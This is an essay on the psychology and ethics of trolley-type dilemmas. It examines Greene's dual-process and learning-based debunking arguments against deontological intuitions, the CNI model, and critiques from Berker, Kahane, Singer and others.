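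Greene's main answer to critics who doubt there are two processes is that brain damage can affect one without the other. Patients with damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex are more willing than other people to say they would push the man off the footbridge. Greene's work with Amitai Shenhav also suggests that the brain combines an emotional reaction with an assessment of the results before people reach an overall judgment. So a dual-process theory can allow for compromises, but it has to explain how the two inputs combine. The compromises matter to the psychological claim mainly because they show that many people don't treat even the rule against killing civilians as absolute. These people could be threshold deontologists, or consequentialists who distrust the forecast.

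Bertram Gawronski and colleagues have tried to separate these influences with the CNI model. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain why a preference for pushing the man is ambiguous. People with psychopathic traits are more likely than others to approve of pushing him, but probably because they care less about harming someone, not because they care more about saving lives. Someone who refuses to push may also just dislike taking action. To find out whether that is the reason, you could ask about a man falling off the bridge in front of the trolley. If you don't grab his arm, he will die and his body will save the five. Someone who refuses to push because killing is wrong might well grab his arm, but someone who prefers to do nothing will let him fall.

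The model therefore uses four versions of each story. In one story, you run a hospital where a student has caught a virus. In two versions, you can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a medicine that will kill her, which a moral norm forbids. In the other two, she will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment. A norm of care requires you to do this, but it may spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

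According to the model, people answer based on the consequences with probability *C*. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability *N*. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability *I*. The chance that someone will give the medicine when the virus is deadly is therefore *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). The table shows two imaginary groups that both have an *I* of 0.5. Group A has a *C* of 0.33 and an *N* of 0.5, and group B has a *C* of 0.2 and an *N* of 0.25.

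| Version | Group A would act | Group B would act |
|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine, deadly virus | 50% | 50% |
| Give the fatal medicine, stomach cramps | 17% | 30% |
| Send the student home, stomach cramps | 83% | 70% |
| Send the student home, deadly virus | 50% | 50% |

The first version has the same structure as the footbridge case, and the groups look identical in it. But group B cares less about both the consequences and the norm, and is more willing to kill the student to prevent a few stomach cramps. A study that used only the first version would miss these differences.

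Dual-process theories generally suggest that careful thought makes people more consequentialist. The evidence for this is mixed, and Patil et al. (2021) describe it as much less consistent than the evidence linking emotion with deontological judgments. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) looked at what people think about as well as how much. In its first experiment, 165 people judged 48 dilemmas. Half followed their gut reactions, and the other half thought about reasons to justify their answers, some of which they expected to have to explain.

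On the dilemmas that resembled the footbridge case, the two halves gave much the same answers. The CNI model, however, showed that people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms. They were also more willing to act, which may have hidden the difference in the simpler comparison. The greater sensitivity to norms appeared in all three experiments and didn't depend on how long people took to answer. Thinking about intuitions did not have the same effect. Sensitivity to consequences did not change reliably when people thought about reasons.

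These results count against the view that deontological judgments are just automatic reactions that people would correct on reflection. But they don't show that the norms are right. People who expect to explain themselves may choose the answer that others will approve of, and breaking a norm is often harder to defend in public than following it.

Critics have also questioned the model. *Consequences norms and inaction* notes that people often take "do" in the rule "do no harm" to mean acting or directly causing something, so some of what the model counts as a mere preference for inaction may be respect for a moral norm. Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin also objected to the wording of the dilemmas and argued that the findings change if one sets up the model differently. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, defended the model against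 their objections. The dispute makes the exact size of each influence uncertain, but it doesn't justify returning to the older practice of inferring a person's moral theory from a single yes-or-no answer.

### Learning from outcomes and the ground of a rule

People learn from outcomes in moral matters, and some of what they learn consists of stored values. There is better evidence that adults use outcomes to adjust how much they rely on moral rules than that children acquire the rules this way. Examples, approval and the search for coherence also shape moral beliefs, and careful thought can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. The psychological claim is therefore partly true, but too simple as a general account of where moral rules come from.

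Maier and colleagues suggest that "everyone might be a consequentialist learner", whatever moral principles they hold. They distinguish this from consequentialism, because they treat rules and cost-benefit reasoning as decision procedures, not as criteria of rightness. People can learn from the results of following a rule even if those results aren't what makes it binding, just as they can learn arithmetic by counting matches.

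It is also unclear what counts as an outcome. In the theory that Maier and colleagues tested, people learn from their own moral evaluation of a past decision, which depends partly on the results but can also depend on what they think of the act itself. Someone who believes that pushing the man off the ladder wronged him can regard the decision as bad even though the other passengers survived, and will learn from that. The learning rule works equally well with Ross's values and with Bentham's, so finding that people use it doesn't show whose values are correct.

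A different kind of result would support the stored-estimate account more strongly. If people kept seeing secret promises do no good, and gradually stopped feeling bound by them while still feeling bound by other promises, that would be good evidence that the feeling had depended on consequences all along. A deontologist could still say that these people no longer recognized a duty they had.

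## The argument that stored values discredit deontological intuitions

Joshua Greene thinks that if most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because of a stored aversion to violence, they have a reason to distrust their refusal. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses its support because of how people came to hold it. Greene has revised it several times since 2008, and an objection that defeats one version may not work against a later one.

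### Deontology as rationalisation

Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* gives the 2008 version of the argument. The title comes from Nietzsche, who joked that Kant wanted to prove, in a way that would baffle ordinary people, that ordinary people were right. Greene describes an experiment in which people chose one of several pairs of pantyhose in a row and then explained their choice. They mentioned the knit or the sheerness, but the pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer the ones on the right. Greene suspects that deontological philosophers do something similar. Strong emotions make them feel that certain acts must never be done, and they build a theory of rights and duties to explain why.

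The argument took its claim about emotion from the dual-process theory. For most of human history people could injure one another only at close range, so Greene thought evolution had probably given us a primitive alarm against hitting and pushing, but none against throwing a switch. He allowed that consequentialist judgments involve feeling too, but suspected that this feeling works more like a currency, which people can weigh, than like an alarm.

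Greene compared the deontologist to Alice, who goes on many dates and says that she looks for qualities like humour and kindness. In fact she likes every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. Humour and kindness may be good reasons for liking someone, but they don't explain whom Alice likes. If emotional alarm predicts deontologists' conclusions in the same way, Greene argued, their theories are probably rationalisations too. Deontologists who deny this have to explain a remarkable coincidence between their evolved feelings and an independent moral truth.

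Kant distinguished acting from sympathy from acting from duty, so it may seem odd to call an emotional reaction deontological. Greene answers with a story about a tropical people whose dictionary defines water as a clear, drinkable liquid. When a young explorer finds ice on a mountain and says it is water, an elder replies that it can't be, because it isn't liquid. The elder knows the definition but doesn't know what water is. Greene argues that philosophers could likewise define deontology correctly without knowing that it is really a pattern of emotional thinking. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, finds this as implausible as claiming that "Goldbach's conjecture", the name of a statement about numbers, refers to digestion.

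Alice's taste in men is suspicious because it predicts all her choices, but Dean (2010), in *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?*, argues that alarm at close-range violence predicts only a small part of what deontologists believe. It doesn't explain duties to keep promises, pay taxes or give one's children a healthy diet. It doesn't even explain all judgments about serious injury. In one of Greene's dilemmas, participants judged whether you may hire a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and cut out one of his eyes for you. Greene's team classified this as an impersonal case, a type that produced relatively little activity in brain areas linked with emotion, but 97% of participants condemned it.

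Greene could add other emotions to the list, such as disgust. But duties often conflict, as when a teacher owes her students careful grading and her children her time. If each duty had its own alarm, both alarms would sound, and Dean points out that something else would have to decide between them. Kant is also a poor example of a philosopher who defends his reactions to particular cases. He began with general claims about morality, such as that its requirements apply to everyone, and published his detailed account of particular duties twelve years after the *Groundwork*. A philosopher can still favour a general principle because they expect it to lead to the right conclusions, but a brain scan of someone considering the footbridge case is not enough to show this.

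Heinzelmann (2018), in *Deontology Defended*, questions whether the evidence links emotion with deontology in particular. Besides the scans, Greene cites people's disgust at harmless acts and their greater willingness to help a victim they can identify. Heinzelmann replies that these findings fit equally well with the view that emotion determines all moral judgments. Greene distinguishes alarms from currencies to exclude that view, but he then has to explain why an alarm should be a worse guide to what is right than a currency.

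The claim that deontological philosophy as a whole is rationalisation therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Philosophers who build their theories mainly from reactions to cases of violence could still be rationalising, and the later versions of Greene's argument work better against them.

### What makes a factor irrelevant

Berker tried to identify which part of Greene's case was supposed to discredit deontological intuitions. The fact that they involve emotion isn't enough, because many philosophers think emotions help people recognise what matters. Calling them heuristics isn't enough either, because, as Sunstein found with torture, we can't identify a shortcut's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Some shortcuts are also always right, such as testing whether 471 is divisible by 3 by checking whether the sum of its digits is. The evolutionary argument would also discredit consequentialist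 intuitions and the ability to do mathematics, since they have an evolutionary history too.

Greene's best argument, according to Berker, is that deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", which makes no moral difference, so the intuitions have no authority. Berker doubts that they respond to closeness. In one of Kamm's cases, a trolley is heading for five people sitting on a giant revolving tray. You can push the tray to swing them clear, but the tray will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although you would be starting a new threat that kills someone directly.

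Berker's main objection is that we need a moral judgment, not a brain scan, to decide that closeness is morally irrelevant. Once we have made that judgment, we no longer need to know which part of the brain produced the intuition. Suppose scientists found a brain region that was active whenever people made a certain mistake in logic, and also whenever they judged infanticide to be wrong. The scan might lead us to check whether our reasons for condemning infanticide contained the same mistake, but nobody would conclude from it that infanticide is permissible. Berker compares this to a friend's suggestion to try a certain theorem, which may lead you to a proof but isn't part of it.

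In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he describes as work in progress, Greene (2010) replied that a scientific finding can be essential to a moral argument even if it is not enough on its own. For example, research suggests that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death-penalty cases. If we add that race ought to be irrelevant, it follows that some of those decisions are unfair. The added premise is moral, not scientific, but we wouldn't have reached the conclusion without the research.

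Greene is right about this, and the example shows that experiments can matter to ethics. But he accepts that the argument doesn't depend on neuroscience. A survey of verdicts is enough to show that race affects juries, and a survey of moral judgments can show what affects them. Berker's criticism still holds for brain scans in particular.

Greene and Berker also disagreed about the evidence for two competing processes. In Greene's first scanning study, people who approved of close-range harm seemed to take longer to answer, as if they had to override an emotional reaction. Berker noted that the comparison included cases with no real dilemma, where nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm, and that the difference disappeared without those cases. Greene accepted this but pointed to a later experiment in which a distracting task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones. Berker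 thinks the theory should also have predicted that the task would make consequentialist answers less common, which it didn't.

### The difference a push makes

Greene's best evidence that an irrelevant factor affects moral judgments comes from an experiment he and several colleagues published in 2009. They gave different groups of people different versions of the footbridge case. Greene reports the following results.

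| How you get the man onto the track | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

In all four versions the man dies and his body saves the five. Touch and distance make little difference to people's judgments. Personal force matters, meaning that your own muscles supply the force that strikes him. The researchers also asked whether people doubted that a push would stop the trolley, since such doubts might be a good reason to object to pushing. Allowing for these doubts reduced the difference between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

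Hardly anyone believes that the use of muscles matters morally, so a deontologist can't accuse Greene of assuming consequentialism here. Greene later called this the direct route from psychology to ethics, and it works, but only within limits.

The argument has limited scope. Suppose everyone who would accept pushing the man by hand would also accept opening the trapdoor with the nearby switch. Then of every 100 people, 31 would accept both acts, 41 would reject both, and 28 would reject only the push. Personal force explains the judgments of the 28. But 41 of the 69 people who reject the push, about 59%, would also reject opening the trapdoor, so most of the opposition to the push has some other source.

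The results also leave open which judgment is mistaken. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell have made this point about the ordinary switch and footbridge cases. If there is no relevant difference between two cases, we should judge them alike, but we could do that by approving of both or by condemning both. The 28 people may exaggerate the wrong of pushing, or they may overlook a wrong when a switch makes it feel remote. Likewise, if race affects the juries' decisions, they may be too harsh to one group or too lenient to another.

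Greene answers that consequentialist reasoning can't be responsible for the difference, because a consequentialist counts the deaths, and the number is the same in every version. The automatic reaction must therefore be responsible. He adds that people made more consequentialist judgments just after working on tricky math problems that taught them to distrust their first answers. This is good evidence that an automatic reaction produces the difference, but it doesn't show whether the mistake is reacting in some versions or failing to react in others.

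The same research found that people care whether a death is a means to saving the five or only a side effect. Many deontologists think this distinction matters, so Greene can't call it irrelevant without assuming they are wrong. He hopes to show that people's sensitivity to it is a by-product of how the brain represents plans, and that nobody will want to defend any of the factors that draw people away from consequentialism. But the ability to prove theorems may also be a by-product, so a way of thinking isn't unreliable just because it is one.

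### Problems that nobody has had practice with

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene added an indirect route that doesn't require a list of irrelevant factors. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary portraits and landscapes, but a photographer trying something new has to adjust the camera by hand. In moral thinking, emotional reactions are the automatic settings and conscious reasoning is the manual mode.

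Lott (2016) sets out and criticises Greene's argument in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*. One premise, the Central Tension Principle, is that automatic reactions mainly support deontological judgments and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones. The other, the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, is that we should rely less on automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that neither our own experience nor that of our culture or ancestors has prepared us for it. Since automatic reactions improve only by trial and error, it would be a miracle if they handled such problems well. Greene concludes that we should approach unfamiliar problems by asking what will have the best consequences.

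His examples of unfamiliar problems are plausible. They include global warming, which humanity is facing for the first time, and the chance to save distant strangers at little cost. But he also treats a problem as probably unfamiliar if people who agree on the non-moral facts still disagree about it. People have argued about war and punishment for thousands of years, so lasting disagreement about a problem is poor evidence that they lack experience with it.

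Experience may also fail to correct a moral mistake, because familiarity makes a reaction reliable only if the feedback is related to right and wrong. A child who touches a hot stove learns at once that it was a mistake, but someone who wrongly condemns a harmless relationship may never discover the error. Slave-owners had plenty of practice with slavery, and they profited from believing that it was right.

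Greene argues in his notes that the advice about unfamiliar problems holds whatever moral standard we use. He is right about untrained habits, which would be unreliable by Kant's standard as well as Bentham's. But this doesn't establish consequentialism, because the manual mode, as Greene describes it, includes applying explicit moral rules and checking judgments for consistency, and a Kantian does both. We can know that we should think carefully about the footbridge case without knowing whether to think about the number of deaths or about what the man could agree to. Greene also believes that deontological thinking is a major obstacle to ending poverty, but he acknowledges the worry that defending consequentialism by its good consequences begs the question.

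The argument depends heavily on the Central Tension Principle, which is an empirical claim. Michael Dale and Bertram Gawronski have used research with the CNI model to challenge the dual-process theory behind it. In the experiments by Ng and colleagues, for example, thinking about reasons didn't make people reliably more sensitive to consequences. Dean cites a study of people with a larger working memory, who should find conscious reasoning easier. They were no more willing than others to harm someone directly for the greater good, except when the victim was going to die anyway. The judgments of the patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex do fit Greene's theory. But evidence that losing an emotional reaction makes people more consequentialist doesn't show that careful thought normally does.

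Greene replies that philosophers, though they reason a great deal, use their reasoning to organise conclusions that their automatic reactions have already reached. One example is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm someone intends, whether as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than a harm that is only a side effect. When researchers changed the order in which they presented cases like the switch and the footbridge, philosophers became more or less likely to endorse the doctrine. The philosophers seem to have been adjusting the principle to fit their reactions.

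Lott observes that this charge differs from the one against Alice, who is wrong about what moves her. A philosopher who fits a principle to intuitions may know that she is doing so. Greene also ignores defences of the doctrine that do more than summarise people's reactions. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats that person as material for a plan, which conflicts with the ideal of a community of free and equal people. If his argument is sound, it doesn't matter that an automatic reaction leads people to the same conclusion.

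Lott turns this into a general objection, arguing that we should judge a moral principle by whether we can find a good justification for it, whatever the origin of our inclination to accept it. If we can't find one, we should give the principle up, or at least become suspicious of it. The science therefore has no essential part in that judgment.

Lott applies the objection to an example that Greene has used several times. A half-brother and half-sister who met as adults fall in love, and both have had operations so that they won't have children. Many people feel that the relationship is wrong. Greene suggests that this feeling evolved to prevent genetic disease, which isn't a risk here, so without some other objection we have no reason to condemn the couple. Lott replies that this conclusion depends entirely on the words "without some other objection". Someone who thinks the relationship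 damages the family has an objection that the evolutionary explanation doesn't answer, and someone who can find no objection should have doubted the feeling before hearing that explanation.

This is too quick, because many philosophers treat a considered judgment about a case as some evidence in itself. Thomson regarded the wrongness of the secret transplant as a fact that moral theories have to fit. Suppose you are undecided about the transplant, and you think people would condemn it with a probability of 90% if it were wrong and 30% if it were not. If you find that they do condemn it, your confidence that it is wrong should rise from 50% to 75%. If you then learn from psychology that they would condemn it with a probability of 90% whether or not it is wrong, your confidence should return to 50%.

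But a successful debunking argument only removes evidence that the operation is wrong. It provides no evidence that the operation is right, so your confidence that it is wrong has not fallen below 50%. The argument also threatens Thomson more than Kant and Quinn, who offer arguments that don't start from a reaction to a case.

### Three philosopher rats

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, ties the argument directly to learning theory. He starts with the sated rat that keeps pressing the lever and imagines asking such rats why they do it. One says it presses from duty, which it hopes to derive from pure rodent reason. Another thinks only a rat of defective character could sit unmoved in front of such a lever. A third notices that the pressing is doing nobody any good. She still feels that she must press the lever, and she knows such feelings are generally worth heeding, but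 she concludes that this one is probably misleading and takes a rest.

Greene's rats stand for Kant, Aristotle and Mill. By this time Greene had come to think that people mostly learn their aversion to violence rather than inherit it, and Peter Railton had argued that learned intuitions can be very wise. Greene agrees, provided the learner has good data and good training. Good data means that the cases a person learned from are representative of the cases to which they apply the lesson. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Good training means that the feedback matches the values of whoever is judging the results. A rat whose favourite food contains a slow, tasteless poison gets plenty of representative experience, but the food keeps rewarding it for eating until it dies.

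Greene thinks many intuitions about public controversies are unreliable because of bad training. People who learn which opinions about abortion or climate change win approval are learning to get along with their own group, and people in another group learn the opposite. He blames bad data for mistaken intuitions about philosophers' cases, since violence against an innocent person almost always ends badly, but the footbridge case stipulates that this time it ends as well as possible.

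Even a case that sounds realistic can have this problem. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism might support slavery if slavery produced the most happiness. Greene asks whether you would agree to be a slave for half your life to own a slave for the other half. If nobody would, a world in which slavery produced the most happiness would be very different from ours, and a feeling we acquired here may be a poor guide to that world.

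The 2017 argument against trusting such intuitions has the following steps:

1. People's aversion to acts like pushing the man comes mainly from values they have learned to attach to types of act.
2. A value of this kind is reliable only if people learned it from representative cases, with feedback that matched what we value.
3. In the cases people learn from, violence against innocent people nearly always has bad results.
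4. In the footbridge case and others like it, philosophers stipulate that the violence has the best result.
5. So the aversion is not a reliable guide to these cases.
6. The most persuasive objection to consequentialism is that it conflicts with people's intuitions about such cases.
7. So the most persuasive objection to consequentialism is weak.

Ayars's objections to model-free learning as an explanation count against the first step. If people condemn the push because they recognise that it breaks a rule, a learned aversion explains at most part of their judgment. But the argument doesn't depend on model-free learning. Greene allows that some moral intuitions may come from an unconscious causal model, and argues that these would also be inflexible. He compares them to intuitions about grammar. If the rules of English changed tonight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong tomorrow.

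The sixth step is more doubtful, because many of the cases deontologists rely on are ordinary. Manufacturers do run short of widgets, and the storm that kept the ship at the dock was real. People who think the manufacturer should compensate the disappointed company have plenty of relevant experience, so their intuition may satisfy both of Greene's conditions. In ordinary cases, however, a consequentialist can usually find some benefit that explains the same verdict. Deontologists invented cases about secret transplants and deathbed promises to remove those benefits. If Greene is right, deontologists can keep the evidence from ordinary cases but have to rely less on the cases that best separate the two theories.

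### What the aversion was for

The argument depends most on inferring step 5 from steps 2–4, because whether a set of cases is representative depends on what a person is trying to learn from it. Suppose a child has seen 100 people pushed. Each time, somebody was hurt who hadn't agreed to it, and the total result was bad, so the child attaches a value of −10 to pushing. The man on the footbridge hasn't agreed to be hurt either, but pushing him has a good total result. The child's experience is the same whether the −10 is an estimate of total results or a sign that somebody is being wronged. If it is an estimate of total results, it is wrong here, because none of the 100 cases resembles this one in the way that matters. If it is a sign that somebody is being wronged, the 100 cases are representative, because each involved hurting somebody who hadn't agreed to it.

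Greene might answer that learning from reward and punishment is inherently learning about results. But he includes the victim's distress and other people's disapproval among those results, and people may disapprove of a push because it wrongs someone. Appealing to evolution wouldn't help him, since natural selection favours what spreads genes, not what produces the greatest total good.

His definition of good training raises another difficulty, because it requires the feedback to fit the values of "the ultimate evaluators, whoever we happen to be", and some of those evaluators are deontologists. By their standards, a child who learns to recoil from using an unwilling person has been trained well, and her reaction to the footbridge case is a success, even though it is a failure by Bentham's standards.

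The rat example obscures this disagreement because everyone agrees on what the lever is for. But suppose the third rat had promised a companion that she would press it at noon. Her lack of appetite would no longer settle whether she should press the lever. The fact that pressing it did nobody any good would settle this only if promises are binding because of their results.

Calling a deontological intuition a misfire therefore assumes that its function was to predict outcomes, or at least that it ought to have tracked them. Greene needs a moral argument for that assumption.

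A more modest version of his argument doesn't need the assumption. In ordinary life, wronging people and making things worse usually go together, so a person could acquire the same aversion to violence whichever of the two makes violence wrong. That person would recoil from the push whether or not it was wrong, so the strength of the reaction would be poor evidence about a case that separates the two. This removes some of the support for deontology without begging the question, provided that a learned aversion produces the judgment. It doesn't weaken arguments like Quinn's and Kamm's, and it gives no reason to think that pushing the man is right.

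## Whether the same doubt reaches judgments about consequences

To show that pushing the man is right, a consequentialist has to say that five deaths are worse than one. A causal model can predict that one person will die if you push and five will die if you don't, but it can't show that death is bad or that a stranger's death is as bad as a friend's. The consequentialist has to add those values, which also come from evolution, culture and reward. Critics of Greene therefore make the symmetry reply that if an origin of this kind discredits side constraints, it discredits consequentialism too.

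Suppose the man on the bridge is your brother. If you score every death as −1, pushing him scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so you push. If you score your brother's death as −10, pushing him scores −10 and doing nothing still scores −5, so you refuse. Your predictions are the same in both cases, and you could not work out which scores to use by learning more about what each choice would cause.

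### Turning the argument round

A debunking argument against the judgment that five deaths are worse than one could go as follows:

1. People judge five deaths worse than one because deaths distress them, and more deaths usually distress them more.
2. They feel this distress partly because it helped their ancestors to survive and raise children, and partly because adults praised them for caring about others.
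3. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and adults praise whatever they approve of, whether or not death is really bad.
4. So people would judge five deaths worse than one even if it were not true.
5. So the fact that it seems true to them is no evidence that it is.

The same argument applies to impartiality. Children learn to share and take turns, mostly with people they know, and these habits keep the peace in a group whether or not everyone in the world matters equally.

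The argument would fail if people knew these things by reason rather than through a feeling, or if the feeling were itself a response to something really bad. A consequentialist can also say that both sides agree that five deaths are worse than one. Ross would have accepted this, but he denied that results are all that matters, so the consequentialist still has to show that they are. Agreement is also weak evidence if evolution explains it because, as Derek Parfit pointed out about attitudes that everybody shares, we would all have such an attitude even if it were unjustified.

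Greene's 2017 argument is harder to turn against judgments about consequences, because it doesn't reject every value that has a natural origin. It applies to aversions that people learned in ordinary cases and then carry over to cases where the usual results are reversed. The five deaths on the track are as bad for the victims and their families as deaths in ordinary cases, so the argument doesn't undermine the judgment that they are worse than one death. Impartiality towards people on the other side of the world is less secure, because most people learned to care about others in small groups. Judgments about numbers far outside anyone's experience, such as whether eleven million deaths are much worse than ten million, are also less secure.

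### How far the doubt spreads

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) explains why the version based on evolution is hard to limit to only some moral judgments. If you find out that you formed a belief by flipping a coin, you should give it up, because the coin had no connection with the truth. Debunkers think natural selection has no connection with moral truth either. Darwin suggested that if humans had evolved to live like bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

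Greene once used this kind of argument to defend helping distant children. He asked whether we could comfortably ignore them just because evolution happened to make us insensitive to their suffering. Kahane replies that an egoist could ask whether we should make sacrifices for anyone just because evolution happened to make us sensitive to their suffering. We could treat near and distant people consistently by helping everyone or by helping no one. The argument also applies to egoism, since evolution explains why people care about themselves too. Sharon Street has extended the argument to all judgments of value, and Richard Joyce to all moral judgments.

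Such arguments assume there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. If there are none, evolution can't have led anyone away from them. Street therefore concludes that we should give up the assumption, not that nothing matters. Greene may not need the assumption in his 2017 paper, because there he judges whether training is good by the values people actually hold. Concern for five lives meets that standard as easily as a deontologist's concern about using people.

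Kahane doesn't claim that the general argument succeeds. Moral beliefs vary so much between cultures that evolution can't straightforwardly explain them all, and if it influences only some of them, we should lose confidence only in those. But he thinks the affected beliefs would include many of our most basic ones, such as that pain is bad, so a debunker could not undermine deontology without also undermining utilitarianism. This is a serious objection to arguments based only on evolutionary origins, but it has little effect on Greene's finding about personal force, which doesn't depend on where the reaction came from.

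### Impartiality as a truth of reason

In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that the doubt does not extend to utilitarianism. They defended Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, which tells each of us to give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less able to know or achieve it. Evolution would not have favoured belief in this principle, because people who acted on it would have spent time and food on strangers instead of their own children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people discovered it by reasoning. The ability to reason helped our ancestors solve practical problems, and then led people to some truths that were of no use for survival.

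Their main target was egoism, the view that you have reason to pursue only your own good. Roger Crisp objected that evolution would not have favoured pure egoism either, but something more like concern for relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die for one brother, but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. You share on average half your genes with a brother and an eighth with a first cousin, so either group would together carry as many copies of your genes as you do. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, accept this but reply that looking after yourself normally helps to pass on your genes, because you may live to have more children or to help those you have, whereas sacrificing your own good for strangers seldom does.

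Hooker suggested that parts of common-sense morality can survive debunking too. In his example, most people think that, other things being equal, you should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Evolution doesn't readily explain this judgment. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that universal benevolence already implies the judgment, because it favours the larger benefit. They describe their own argument as "persuasive but not decisive".

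A bigger problem is that universal benevolence leaves open what is good for anyone. Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* that if evolution explains any belief about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If such an explanation discredits a belief, we may have to treat everyone's good equally without knowing that pain is bad for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that the belief about pain survives careful reflection, but many people say the same of the belief that they should give their own children priority.

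Reasoning also can't make a conclusion reliable if it starts from an unreliable premise. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, including everyone else's grass doesn't help. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, it is unclear why extending that concern to everyone should make it reliable.

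Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends the belief that pain is bad by reversing the usual explanation. The usual explanation is that injuries hurt, and animals that hated the feeling took more care to avoid injury. Bramble suggests that animals hated pain from the start because it really is bad. Those that happened to feel it when injured then survived better, which is why injuries hurt today. Hatred of pain and painful injuries might instead have evolved together, but then any feeling could have played pain's role, and Bramble thinks pain has a special quality that deserves hatred. This is possible but speculative, since a feeling that evolved to keep animals away from danger might well seem to deserve hatred.

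In *Evolution, utilitarianism, and normative uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) offer a reply that doesn't require certainty that pain is bad. They consider the view that we should weigh each moral possibility by how likely it is. Suppose that, after the debunking argument, you are 10% confident that pain is bad and 90% confident that it doesn't matter. If relieving someone's pain is worth 10 when pain is bad, it has an expected value of 1, so you should do it if it has no downside. But if you were also 10% confident that pain is good, the two possibilities would cancel out. The reply therefore works only if you still have some reason to think pain is bad.

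Even if universal benevolence is a truth of reason, this may not help consequentialists against deontologists. Kahane says that de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that other fully impartial principles may be just as hard to debunk. Evolution would hardly have favoured respecting a stranger's rights at the expense of your own family, and Kant's principle protects strangers and relatives alike. Ross could also accept that everyone's good has equal weight and still deny that you may break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good.

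Crisp has since moved closer to their view. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) imagines a planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others. He finds the wasteful inhabitants more obviously irrational, so he now doubts egoism more than utilitarianism. But the principle he finds undeniable is only that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce the greatest happiness. He points out that this leaves room for rights to outweigh happiness, so a deontologist can accept it.

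### Whether a model is easier to correct

Greene concedes that being good at prediction doesn't protect anyone from bad training. The slow poison in his example would kill a model-based rat as surely as a model-free one. But Greene thinks the model-based rat is "closer to a solution". If it understood English, you could tell it that the food will kill it, and it could add this fact to its model. A model-free rat has no model to add the fact to, so it would have to keep feeling sick after eating until the food lost its appeal.

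This is an advantage, but the explanation works only because the rat already wants to live. It corrects the rat's prediction without changing its values. A slave-owner who cared only about his own family could understand very well what slavery did to other people and still see no reason to stop. To change his mind, you would have to appeal to something else he valued, or convince him that he had no good reason to treat his family's suffering differently from other people's.

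Deontologists can correct their judgments with new information too. Suppose a patient agrees to donate a kidney, and the surgeon then learns that someone had drugged the patient. A surgeon who cares about consent will call off the operation at once. A model can represent who agreed to what as well as who will live or die, so the advantages of having a model don't show that only outcomes matter.

Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, raise a related question about theories like Greene's. Greene says that conscious reasoning produces better judgments than automatic reactions do. If he means morally better, he needs a moral standard to show it. He could instead mean more useful for widely shared goals, such as reducing conflict, but then he needs evidence that these judgments have that effect.

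### Origins that support a belief

Learning where a belief came from can also make it more credible. Most philosophers trust their eyesight more when they learn how it evolved, because animals that saw accurately were more likely to survive. In the earlier transplant example, finding that people condemned the secret operation raised your confidence that it was wrong from 50% to 75%. That assumed a 30% chance that they would condemn it even if it were not wrong. If psychologists could show that this chance was only 5%, your confidence should rise to about 95%. The title of a 2017 paper by the philosopher Victor Kumar uses the term "moral vindications."

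Peter Railton's *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) suggests how an intuition could come to deserve this kind of trust. Railton describes emotion as part of a flexible learning system that keeps updating a person's sense of what is good or bad in their surroundings. He calls this attunement, and he rejects the idea that moral feelings are just reactions that certain situations trigger.

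In Railton's main example, a lawyer is defending a man accused of murder. She has strong evidence but senses that she isn't reaching the jury. She increasingly feels that she should drop her usual detached manner and speak from the heart. She does, and wins the case. Her feeling comes from years of experience with people, and is neither a reflex nor a conclusion she reasoned her way to.

Greene answers with a prosecutor who is even better attuned to the jury and subtly plays on its racial fears until it convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers have learned what moves a jury, but only one uses this skill for a good purpose. The example shows that people can learn a great deal they cannot explain, but not that what they learn is right.

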